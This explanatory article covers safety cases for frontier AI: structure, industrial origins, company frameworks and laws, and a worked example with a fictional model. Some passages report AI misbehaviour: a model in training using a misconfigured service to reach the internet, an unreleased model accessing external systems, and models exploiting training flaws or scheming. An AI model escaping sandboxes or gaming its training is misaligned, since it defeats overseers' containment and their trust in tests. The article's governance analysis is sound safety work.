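# Safety cases for frontier AI deployment decisions

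## What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write them, usually because a regulator will not let them operate without one. More recently, AI developers and governments have become interested in using safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The developer of such a model has to decide whether to offer it to the public when it might help somebody break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that other people can check them.

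The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes the definition in the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, under which a safety case must make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Specifying the use and environment matters because nobody can show that a system is safe for every use in every place.

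*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that a van is safe enough to drive on paved roads with up to a tonne of cargo. The scope is that model of van, on those roads, with that load, so the safety case doesn't cover rough ground or cargo stacked against one side. The objectives define "safe enough", perhaps as drivers losing control of this van no more often than of comparable vans. The arguments explain why the van meets the objectives, and the evidence includes brake tests and crash tests.

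Buhl and colleagues sketch the same parts for an AI model. The scope is a model that anyone with a free online account can reach through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model over the internet), while a second AI system watches for misuse and flags it to staff. Under the scope, the developer must write a new case once users could have gained more than a year's worth of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, or once further training passes a set amount. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event killing a thousand people or more below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities such an event would require. The evidence is test results, experts' judgements about which abilities would be dangerous, a forecast of later improvement, and a report by outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults.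 Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. They expect early AI cases to use looser objectives, such as staying under a set level of ability, until developers can measure risk more directly.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The top-level claim is the statement that the whole case has to establish, here that the van is safe enough on paved roads. It is too broad to test, so the writer breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on something a reviewer can inspect. One smaller claim is that the brakes stop the loaded van within 40 metres from 80 km/h, and the test report is the evidence for it. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims.

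*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces this way of laying out reasoning to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin in the 1950s. Arguments in a safety case are mostly inductive, meaning the evidence makes the claim more probable without proving it. Writers and reviewers therefore have to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Hawkins separates two kinds. A rebutting challenge is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of a van whose brakes failed on an ordinary road. An undercutting challenge removes the support for a claim without showing that it is false. If the test drivers braked only on dry tarmac, their report gives no reason to believe the brakes work in the rain, though they may well do so. Undercutting is a constant worry with AI models, since a low score on a test of hacking skill is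 weak evidence that a model lacks that skill if the testers prompted it badly.

Engineers commonly draw such arguments in one of two notations. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) came from the British consultancy Adelard, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) from the University of York. The van looks like this in each:

```
CAE
Claim       The van is safe enough on paved roads with up to a tonne of cargo
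Argument    The van is safe enough if it controls each known hazard
  Claim       The brakes stop the loaded van within 40 m from 80 km/h
  Argument    The track tests cover the loads and surfaces in the scope
  Evidence    Brake test report

GSN
Goal        The van is safe enough on paved roads with up to a tonne of cargo
Context     Van design document; list of known hazards
Strategy    Argue hazard by hazard
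  Goal        The brakes stop the loaded van within 40 m from 80 km/h
  Solution    Brake test report
```

CAE and GSN hold nearly the same content. In CAE, "argument" means the justification for one step, so the writer has to explain why the track tests are good enough. In GSN, the word covers the whole hierarchy of claims, and a writer who wants to defend the tests can attach a separate argument at that point. GSN also has a separate place for context. Hawkins shows why that helps, using an insulin pump as an example. His top-level claim is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", and he defines each loose term. The design document identifies the pump, the treatment guidelines define routine use, and "adequately safe" means that every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable, a standard test in British safety law. The hazard log lists three hazards (blood sugar too low, blood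 sugar too high, infection), so three smaller claims sit under the top one. A reader who thinks a fourth hazard is missing from the log can see exactly where the argument would fail.

### Checklists, system cards and safety frameworks

Older methods of assurance also produce a great deal of evidence, but they usually leave out the argument. Rushby (2016) gives the example of DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical code with no documented rationale. A supplier that meets all 71 has shown that it followed the standard, but whoever wrote the standard is responsible for explaining why following it makes the software safe. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the software is safe, because the top-level claim is about an outcome rather than about good design practice or thorough testing.

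A system card, the report that an AI developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and results, comes closer to a safety case. Buhl and colleagues think that system cards arguably already contain a safety argument, namely that the model is too weak to do serious harm. But a safety case has to state what score would have been alarming and whether the tests would have caught a dangerous ability, and a developer can publish a system card without stating either.

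A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which risks it measures, which thresholds it uses, and what it must do when a model crosses one. It covers all the company's models, whereas a safety case covers one. The developer can use the framework in the safety case, for instance to argue that the model stays below every threshold. Buhl and colleagues insist that the developer must also show that models below those thresholds are safe enough to deploy.

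Unlike a system card, a safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. If the developer ran out of time to test for some danger, a system card will just lack that result, but in a safety case a claim will be left unsupported. The top-level claim is then unsupported too, unless the writer can find other grounds for it.

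### Origin in industrial accidents

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that a plant was safe by showing that it followed specific design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could follow the rules without examining the dangers of its plant as a whole. Hawkins names three disasters behind the change: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha fire of 1988.

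The disaster on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that the operator should have to submit a safety case for each of its installations (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Under regulations made in 1992, nobody could lawfully operate an installation in British waters after November 1995 until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator, had accepted its safety case (HSE, 1995, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*). Rail and nuclear regulators similarly made licences depend on safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence came to require one for all the equipment it buys. Kelly (2003) described the general movement in Europe as a shift of responsibility back onto developers and operators.

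Wilkinson, who regulated offshore installations for HSE in the 1990s, points out in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Cullen wanted fixed requirements as well as safety cases, and that Britain and Australia kept both.

### Writer, reviewer and decision-maker

The developer writes the safety case, somebody else reviews it, and a third person or group makes the decision. Inside a company, these might be a safety-case team, an internal review team and senior management. In a regulated industry, one body can both review the case and decide, as HSE does offshore. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe this process as a loop, in which the reviewer or the decision-maker can reject the case and return it to the writer with comments. Writing for AISI, they also conceded that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety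 case for a frontier model, partly because researchers could not say how far test results would hold outside the test.

A safety case can support several decisions: whether to start or continue training a model, whether to let the developer's own staff and systems use it (internal deployment), whether to release it to a limited group of customers, and whether to release it to everyone. These decisions differ in scope, so approval for one does not carry over to the next. For example, staff may have wider access to a model than customers, but there are fewer of them and the company knows who they are. The case also remains useful after release. If someone publishes a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), the response team can look up which claims depended on those safeguards and judge whether they still hold.

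### Whether safety cases work

There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the method's value "poor", even though all three work at York, where much of it was developed. The main study they found was a NASA report, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill's *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), which relied on published literature and practitioners' accounts of their own experience. Direct evidence is hard to get, partly because major accidents are rare and no company will assure the same system twice by different methods to compare the results.

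Practitioners mostly speak well of safety cases. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that nine practitioners generally found them helpful for communicating safety arguments. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which reported that some offshore companies had never before examined their operations in such a structured way. These opinions deserve some weight, but Habli and colleagues note that engineers would also express them if writing the case merely gave them the impression that it was valuable.

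HSE's evaluation of the offshore regime compared operators' estimates of the risk at 13 installations before and after the repairs and changes promised in their safety cases. Expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or about 70%. These figures were predictions by the operators and their contractors, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall. HSE warned that commercial pressures and other reforms since Piper Alpha had probably contributed. The industry spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion complying with the regulations, and managers complained of bureaucracy.

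HSE's review record is perhaps better evidence than the risk figures. By March 1995 its assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before HSE would accept their cases, and another 575 that might have blocked acceptance. In response, operators installed new equipment and better fire protection for escape routes. This is reasonable evidence that a case changes a system when a regulator with the power to refuse it reads it closely, but it does not show that argued cases work better than good rules. Rushby observes that DO-178C "seems to work", since no aircraft incident had been caused by faulty implementation of software, although several had been caused by faults in the requirements given to the programmers. Rules probably suit a technology that changes slowly and comes in a few standard designs. Wilkinson makes this point about American nuclear submarines, which he contrasts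 with oil platforms, whose designs vary greatly. Buhl and colleagues think frontier AI is too new and changes too fast to write adequate rules in advance.

The best-known objection to safety cases comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Hawkins takes the objection seriously and adds that the bias is stronger when work on the safety case starts after the design is finished, because by then everyone needs the system to be found safe. Leveson also wrote that industries using safety cases, including offshore oil, had suffered much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that the North Sea data do not support the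 claim. However, the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, after the safety case regime was in place, so they cannot show how it affected accident rates.

Wilkinson largely grants the point about confirmation bias and answers that a strong regulator exists to challenge the case. Hawkins would have the challenge begin earlier, with the writer stopping after adding each layer of the argument to search for rebutting and undercutting reasons. This should help, but it may not be enough. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that a case free of the bias is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce. The regulator is not immune either. In Rae and Ladkin's exchange (2014) on a system-safety mailing list, under the heading *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Rae recalled Leveson's suggestion that a regulator who works through a developer's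 evidence starts to think like the developer. Ladkin asked in return why this would not affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs just as badly.

Wilkinson's defence therefore depends on who reviews the safety case. The British offshore regulator employed its own assessors and could keep a platform shut. When an AI company writes, reviews and approves its own safety cases, the reviewers work for the organisation that wants to release the model, so Leveson's objection is stronger.

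## Deciding which decisions need a case and who approves them

AI companies largely choose which of their decisions need a written justification. A company's safety framework names the event that triggers the justification, the stage by which it must be ready and the people who can approve it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows that these frameworks typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. But a company can evaluate a model at a given stage without requiring anyone to argue in writing that it is safe to continue.

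### Triggers and approvers at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help.

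Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model meant for outside customers, as well as agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff will use them. It covers an existing model again if the conditions of use change so much that the old report no longer applies, for instance because OpenAI lets customers fine-tune the model. Once a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI also compiles a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could cause severe harm in that deployment, matches each to safeguards, describes how well those safeguards work, and assesses the risk that remains with all of them in place.

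Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. After reading a Safeguards Report, the SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stricter conditions. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. In doubtful cases, the SAG also decides whether the framework covers a model.

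When OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to be ready depends on the risk. For a model with High biological ability, OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, though it needs security controls earlier. For High cybersecurity ability, it must also have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before deploying the model widely inside the company. For High self-improvement ability, the framework lists only security controls. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whatever its plans for release.

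In 2025, OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models became Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company announced a rewrite in August 2026, after its model Astra had neared the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. The published thresholds are therefore a guide to how OpenAI has organised approval, but the company may soon replace them.

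Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report explains how its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards in place fit together, and assesses the overall risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make decisions under the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the directors, oversee them.

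An earlier version of Anthropic's policy included something closer to a safety case for one danger, models that pursue misaligned goals. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, reproduces a commitment to write an "affirmative case" about such models. Anthropic would have had to identify the most immediate risks from them and explain how it had reduced those risks to acceptable levels.

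Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds, which are test results indicating that a model may be approaching a dangerous ability. When a model reaches one, the company draws up a response plan for approval by "appropriate corporate governance bodies". *All the lab's AI safety plans* lists DeepMind's three examples of these bodies: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. DeepMind joins them with "and/or", so an outsider cannot tell from the policy which council would decide on a particular model.

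DeepMind also uses the term "safety case" in its framework. In the September 2025 version, it committed to reviewing a safety case before externally launching a model that had reached a "critical capability level", its term for a dangerous threshold. It extended the review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, a decision that comes much earlier than deployment. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can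 soon be as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that developers did not foresee.

Many of the guidelines concern evidence and safeguards, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several. Developers should review training data both by hand and with AI agents, and penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks. They should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and block a run if this recognition passes a set level. They should also attack their own sandboxes (closed computing environments) to find gaps, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter.

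OpenAI also proposes a stricter approval process than the one in its Preparedness Framework. Several senior managers, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

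A veto held by several people is harder to override than a recommendation from the SAG, but they are all executives of the same company. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and members of the technical staff so that the veto is not held at only one level of management. The guidelines also include written dissents, in which people imagine before the run how it might go wrong. This is a search for defeaters, and confirmation bias makes it the most necessary step.

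The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. The closest thing OpenAI has to a safety case therefore does not cover the decision to release a model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) partly fills this gap by describing reviews at three stages. OpenAI first trains and tests a model in sandboxes (the research stage), then deploys it internally, and then deploys it externally. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and at each stage OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. During training, OpenAI cannot yet rely on the model to behave well, so it relies on monitoring and on sandboxes with no live internet access. Later, when the model has wider access, OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment (its tendency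 to act as its developers intend) and on controls built into the surrounding system.

The post is looser about who approves each step. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. This wording seems to allow a model to move from research to internal use without the SAG having considered it. The written rules of the three companies compare as follows:

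| Document | Trigger | Stage | Who reviews or approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Capabilities Report | A new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold | Before release, and before internal use for some agents | SAG reviews |
| OpenAI, Safeguards Report | High or Critical ability | Before deployment at High; during development at Critical | SAG recommends, leadership decides, board committee oversees |
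| OpenAI, safety case for training (guidelines) | Any frontier reinforcement learning run | Before the run continues | Senior research and safety managers, each with a veto |
| Anthropic, risk report | Every three to six months | Models in use at the time | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with oversight by board and trustees |
| Google DeepMind, response plan and safety case | An alert threshold or critical capability level | Before external launch; before large-scale internal use for some research abilities | One or more of several councils |

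### How these documents compare with a full safety case

As the companies' rules describe them, none of these documents requires the full safety-case method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "defensible" arguments. The companies' documents contain much of the material for such an argument, but they are weaker on what counts as safe enough and on how the evidence leads to the conclusion.

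OpenAI's Safeguards Report has a fairly clear scope because it concerns one proposed deployment and lapses when the conditions change too much. Anthropic's risk report covers several models, so a reader must work out which parts of the reasoning apply to a given model in a given use. The scope of a safety case for training is harder to define because the model changes during the run. The writer could state how much further training or improvement the case allows before someone must write a new one.

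The objectives are the least developed part. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but does not say what probability would be too high. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues set a limit of one in ten million per year. OpenAI may also adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Even under these conditions, a competitor's release can lower the standard for "safe enough".

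OpenAI's framework comes closer to the method in its arguments, because it lists claims that a Safeguards Report might include. For malicious users, the report might claim that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitoring catches misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access can be trusted. A safety case could use the same claims, but it would also have to explain how they combine, for instance whether a jailbreak that defeats the refusals would make the misuse harder for the monitor to detect. The Safeguards Report has to include "notable limitations", but the framework does not require the writer to search for defeaters.

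The gap is wider for a model below the thresholds. If its scores stay under the levels OpenAI set in advance, the SAG may conclude that no further action is needed. This is an inability argument, since the model is presumed safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. Yet OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better prompts and tools. A lower bound cannot show that an ability is absent. The writer of a safety case would need to argue that the tests came close enough to the model's full ability, or that the threshold leaves enough margin for improvement. Under the framework, OpenAI should take this uncertainty into account, but a Capabilities Report consists of test results and notes on how to interpret them.

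Anthropic's risk reports are better in this respect because they have to connect abilities, threats and safeguards to a judgement about overall risk. Anthropic's policy allows, but does not require, breaking that judgement into smaller claims that each rest on evidence. DeepMind's framework explicitly calls for a safety case but also leaves its form open.

OpenAI's training guidelines have the opposite weakness. They specify the evidence and precautions in detail, but, as with the aviation software standard DO-178C, a team could follow every item and still not have explained why the run was safe. thezvi calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but does not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

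### What the law requires in writing

Laws on frontier AI now require some of this in writing, though they too do not require a safety case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the document that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The governance framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal duties.

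The European code comes closest to requiring an argument. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what reasonably foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. A reviewer can use those conditions to identify which events should reopen the decision.

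OpenAI must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training or a serious incident, has materially undermined the justification. Every six months, it must also determine whether the report on its most capable models needs an update. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The second exception could repeatedly excuse a company that releases models often from reconsidering its current model.

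California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. The law sets a lower bar for catastrophe than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's governance framework uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework uses thousands of deaths or injuries. The law also requires these developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public does not receive these summaries. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

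New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit can check a developer's claim that it followed its protocol, but that is different from judging whether the protocol makes a model safe enough.

None of these laws requires a developer to break a top-level claim into smaller claims, or to answer specific reasons for doubting them. Unlike the British offshore regime for oil platforms, they also don't require a regulator's acceptance before release. A developer that files the right documents can release the model on its own authority, although a regulator may act against it later.

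### Proposals for common rules

Companies and governments have also proposed industry-wide rules. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI in November presented its agreements with four outside assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord. The first assessments cover training and internal use, and OpenAI intends them to complement its safety cases in those areas.

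Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a more demanding arrangement in July. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes it as a government-backed standards body, funded by the AI companies and run by a board with a majority of independent experts. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Unlike any voluntary accord, either plan could eventually give a body outside the company the power to refuse a release.

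By the end of September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body for early 2027. thezvi gives its tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In a later statement of its policy goals, OpenAI promised to build voluntary standards with other developers, with or without government support. It said it would also advocate compatible international approaches to measuring abilities and to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". Shared thresholds of this kind would help with a problem in OpenAI's own framework, in which a competitor's weaker safeguards can justify lowering the level of safeguards OpenAI requires.

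But a common threshold would not settle what a company must argue once a model crosses it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects safety cases to be complicated and reviewers to judge them without clear principles, and concludes that it would be hard to write an industry standard for a good one. A standard could more easily specify who must write a case, when it is due and who may reject it. Those rules would be useful, but reviewers at different companies could still require very different levels of proof.

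### Why a case before release comes too late

Much of this process focuses on public release, which is the right time to address risks such as customers using a model to plan a crime. Risks from the model's own actions begin earlier, as soon as it has tools and a network connection. Buhl and colleagues define deployment to include applying a system to certain real-world tasks, so internal use can count as deployment.

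A safety case due only before release would have come too late for two incidents at OpenAI in 2026. An unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 20 September, a model still in training used a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported.

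Internal deployment can give a model more access, because employees can connect it to the internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure. A misbehaving model could then leak data or bypass security restrictions. Letting only known staff use the model helps against misuse, but it does little to stop the model from acting on its own. A developer therefore needs a separate safety case for internal use, with a scope that names the tools and systems the model can reach.

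A case written before a training run has to rest on different evidence because nobody can test the resulting model yet. The writer has to argue mainly that the sandbox and the monitoring would contain a model that behaved badly. Tests during the run can then show whether the model has become more capable than the case assumed, so approval becomes a repeated decision. The process is also expensive. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which is easier to justify for a run that could produce a Critical model than for a small update to a weak one.

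Westover argues that even this may be too late. He compares waiting for a dangerous deployment to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes might be weaker than expected. He adds that even if a company never built a dangerous model itself, thieves could steal its research ideas and use them harmfully. A safety case for a training run can partly address the risk of theft by covering the security of the research, but it won't cover methods that leak from other projects.

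His more serious objection, which applies at every stage, is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and that commercial pressure will push approvers to accept a weak one. An earlier deadline cannot solve that problem, but it means approvers face the decision before staff depend on the model and before the company has promised it to customers, when refusing is likely to be easier.

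## Writing the claim, the scope and the argument

Larch 2 is a fictional large language model, used here to show how a developer might write a safety case. It can search the web and write and run code, and its developer wants to offer it to the public through an API. In tests without safeguards, it gave beginners useful help with some steps towards a biological weapon. It is also good at finding flaws in software. The developer therefore has to argue that the release is safe enough despite the model's dangerous abilities.

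### The top-level claim

The claim "Larch 2 will not cause severe harm" cannot be established, because no amount of testing can show that the probability of harm is zero. It is also too vague to refute. If red-teamers got the model to write ransomware, the claim's writer could reply that ransomware is not severe harm, and a reviewer could answer that patients die when hospital computers fail. They could not settle the dispute from the claim, because it doesn't define "severe harm". "Cause" is unclear too, since Larch 2 might help a terrorist who would have succeeded anyway with a search engine and some textbooks.

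The writer can do better with the illustrative threshold from Buhl and colleagues:

> While this safety case is valid, offering Larch 2 within the stated scope creates less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people and that would not have happened without the model.

The final condition is an addition to their sketch. It follows *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which counts only the risk beyond what would exist without the model.

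This claim does not cover an attack that kills 900 people, or economic damage, which OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes. The developer would need separate claims for those. Meeting the threshold may also not be enough. Buhl and colleagues note that other industries often set a limit on risk that nobody may exceed, and a band below it in which the operator must still take every reasonable precaution. Under such a rule, a developer that estimated the risk from Larch 2 at 1 in 20 million would still have to add a cheap safeguard that halved it.

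The threshold also covers every way Larch 2 could cause such an event. If the writer showed that biological weapons, cyberattacks and the model's own actions each carried a risk just under 1 in 10 million, the total could be almost three times the threshold. Each danger therefore needs its own share of the threshold. The developer might allow 4 in 100 million for biological weapons, 3 for cyberattacks and 2 for the model's own actions, and keep 1 in reserve for dangers nobody has listed.

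Some researchers think such numbers are premature. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, argue only that a model poses "no unacceptable cyber risk". They avoid a numerical threshold because nobody can yet measure reliably whether a model meets one, and a number would suggest more rigour than the evidence allows. This is a fair warning, and supporting the Larch 2 figure would take far more testing than any developer does today. But a number at least lets a reviewer see how far the evidence falls short. A writer and a reviewer can agree on the word "unacceptable" while thinking of risks that differ a thousandfold.

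### The scope

Buhl and colleagues recommend that the scope list which later changes the case covers and which require a new one. For Larch 2, it might look like this:

| Item | What the case covers | What requires a new case |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The released version, trained with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Further training with more than 10²⁵ operations, or any training on biology or hacking |
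| Tools | Web search, a code sandbox with no internet access, and software that users connect through the API | Any new tool from the developer, such as control of a computer |
| Users | Anyone who has verified their identity | Anonymous accounts, fine-tuning by customers, or release of the weights |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, daily repairs | Removal or weakening of any of these |
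| Period | Twelve months from release | Expiry |
| Later gains in ability | One year's expected improvement from better prompts and tools | Gains beyond that forecast |

The training limit comes from the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which allows further training with up to 10% of the computation used in the model's initial training. This limit alone would be too loose, because a small amount of training on the right examples can add a dangerous skill or undo a model's refusals. The Larch 2 scope therefore also restricts the subject matter of further training.

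Tools are hard to specify in the scope. The developer can choose which tools it supplies, but anyone with API access can write a program that lets Larch 2 act on other systems. The case has to cover those programs, including ones nobody has written yet, so the scope needs an allowance for later gains. The developer tests Larch 2 with the best prompts and tools available at release, forecasts how much users will improve on those results within a year, and argues that the model would still be safe enough at that higher level. If somebody publishes a program after five months that brings Larch 2 up to the forecast, the allowance is used up and the developer needs a new case, though the old one was meant to last another seven months.

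Releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would change the argument altogether, because anyone could then run Larch 2 without the developer's safeguards. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take a model offline after releasing its weights, because other people will have copied it. The safety case would therefore have to hold for as long as the copies exist.

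A general-purpose model open to the public has a very broad scope, and nobody can examine every way people might use it. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers of more capable models may have to write cases for particular applications instead. If the claim about cyberattacks proved too hard to support, the developer of Larch 2 could release the full model only to security firms it had vetted, and offer the public a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

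### Kinds of argument

Buhl and colleagues describe three general ways to argue that a system is safe enough: estimating its risk directly, comparing it with another system, or showing that it follows accepted guidelines. A developer that has already released a similar model could use a comparison, but any mistake in assessing the old model would carry over to the new case. A series of small increases in risk could also add up to a large one, even if no single comparison looked alarming. The claim for Larch 2 is numerical, so it needs a direct estimate.

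An inability argument is the simplest to review because it needs no assumptions about safeguards or about how the model will choose to behave. Developers can apply it to misuse and to a model's own misconduct, as Google DeepMind did for the latter in a case about scheming (the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend). They can no longer use it once tests show that the model has the ability, or once they can't trust the tests to reveal it.

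The developer then needs a safeguards argument, which accepts that the model has the dangerous ability but claims that the measures around it keep misuse rare enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same division between misuse cases that rely on the model's inability and those that rely on explicit mitigations once it has the ability. The developer can make a safeguards argument only while it controls access to the model and can respond before an attacker finishes.

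The developer can also argue that the model's own dispositions can be trusted, so it would not cause harm even where it could. This argument would matter most for a model able to defeat its safeguards. Buhl and colleagues also mention arguing that other AI systems have verified the model, but then someone has to show that those systems deserve trust. Neither argument has well-established methods behind it, and developers would rely on them mainly for models that could do more damage if the argument were wrong.

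### An inability argument for cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues provide the most detailed template for an inability argument. It connects the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, step by step, to individual test results. Applying the template to Larch 2 shows how many assumptions are needed to make that connection.

The writer first divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Testers know what conventional attacks look like and can check for them. They cannot write a test for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. This approach assumes that the developer would notice a new attack in time and be willing to act. Goemans and colleagues list the failure of either assumption as a defeater, since the harm could come faster than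 the response and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw its product.

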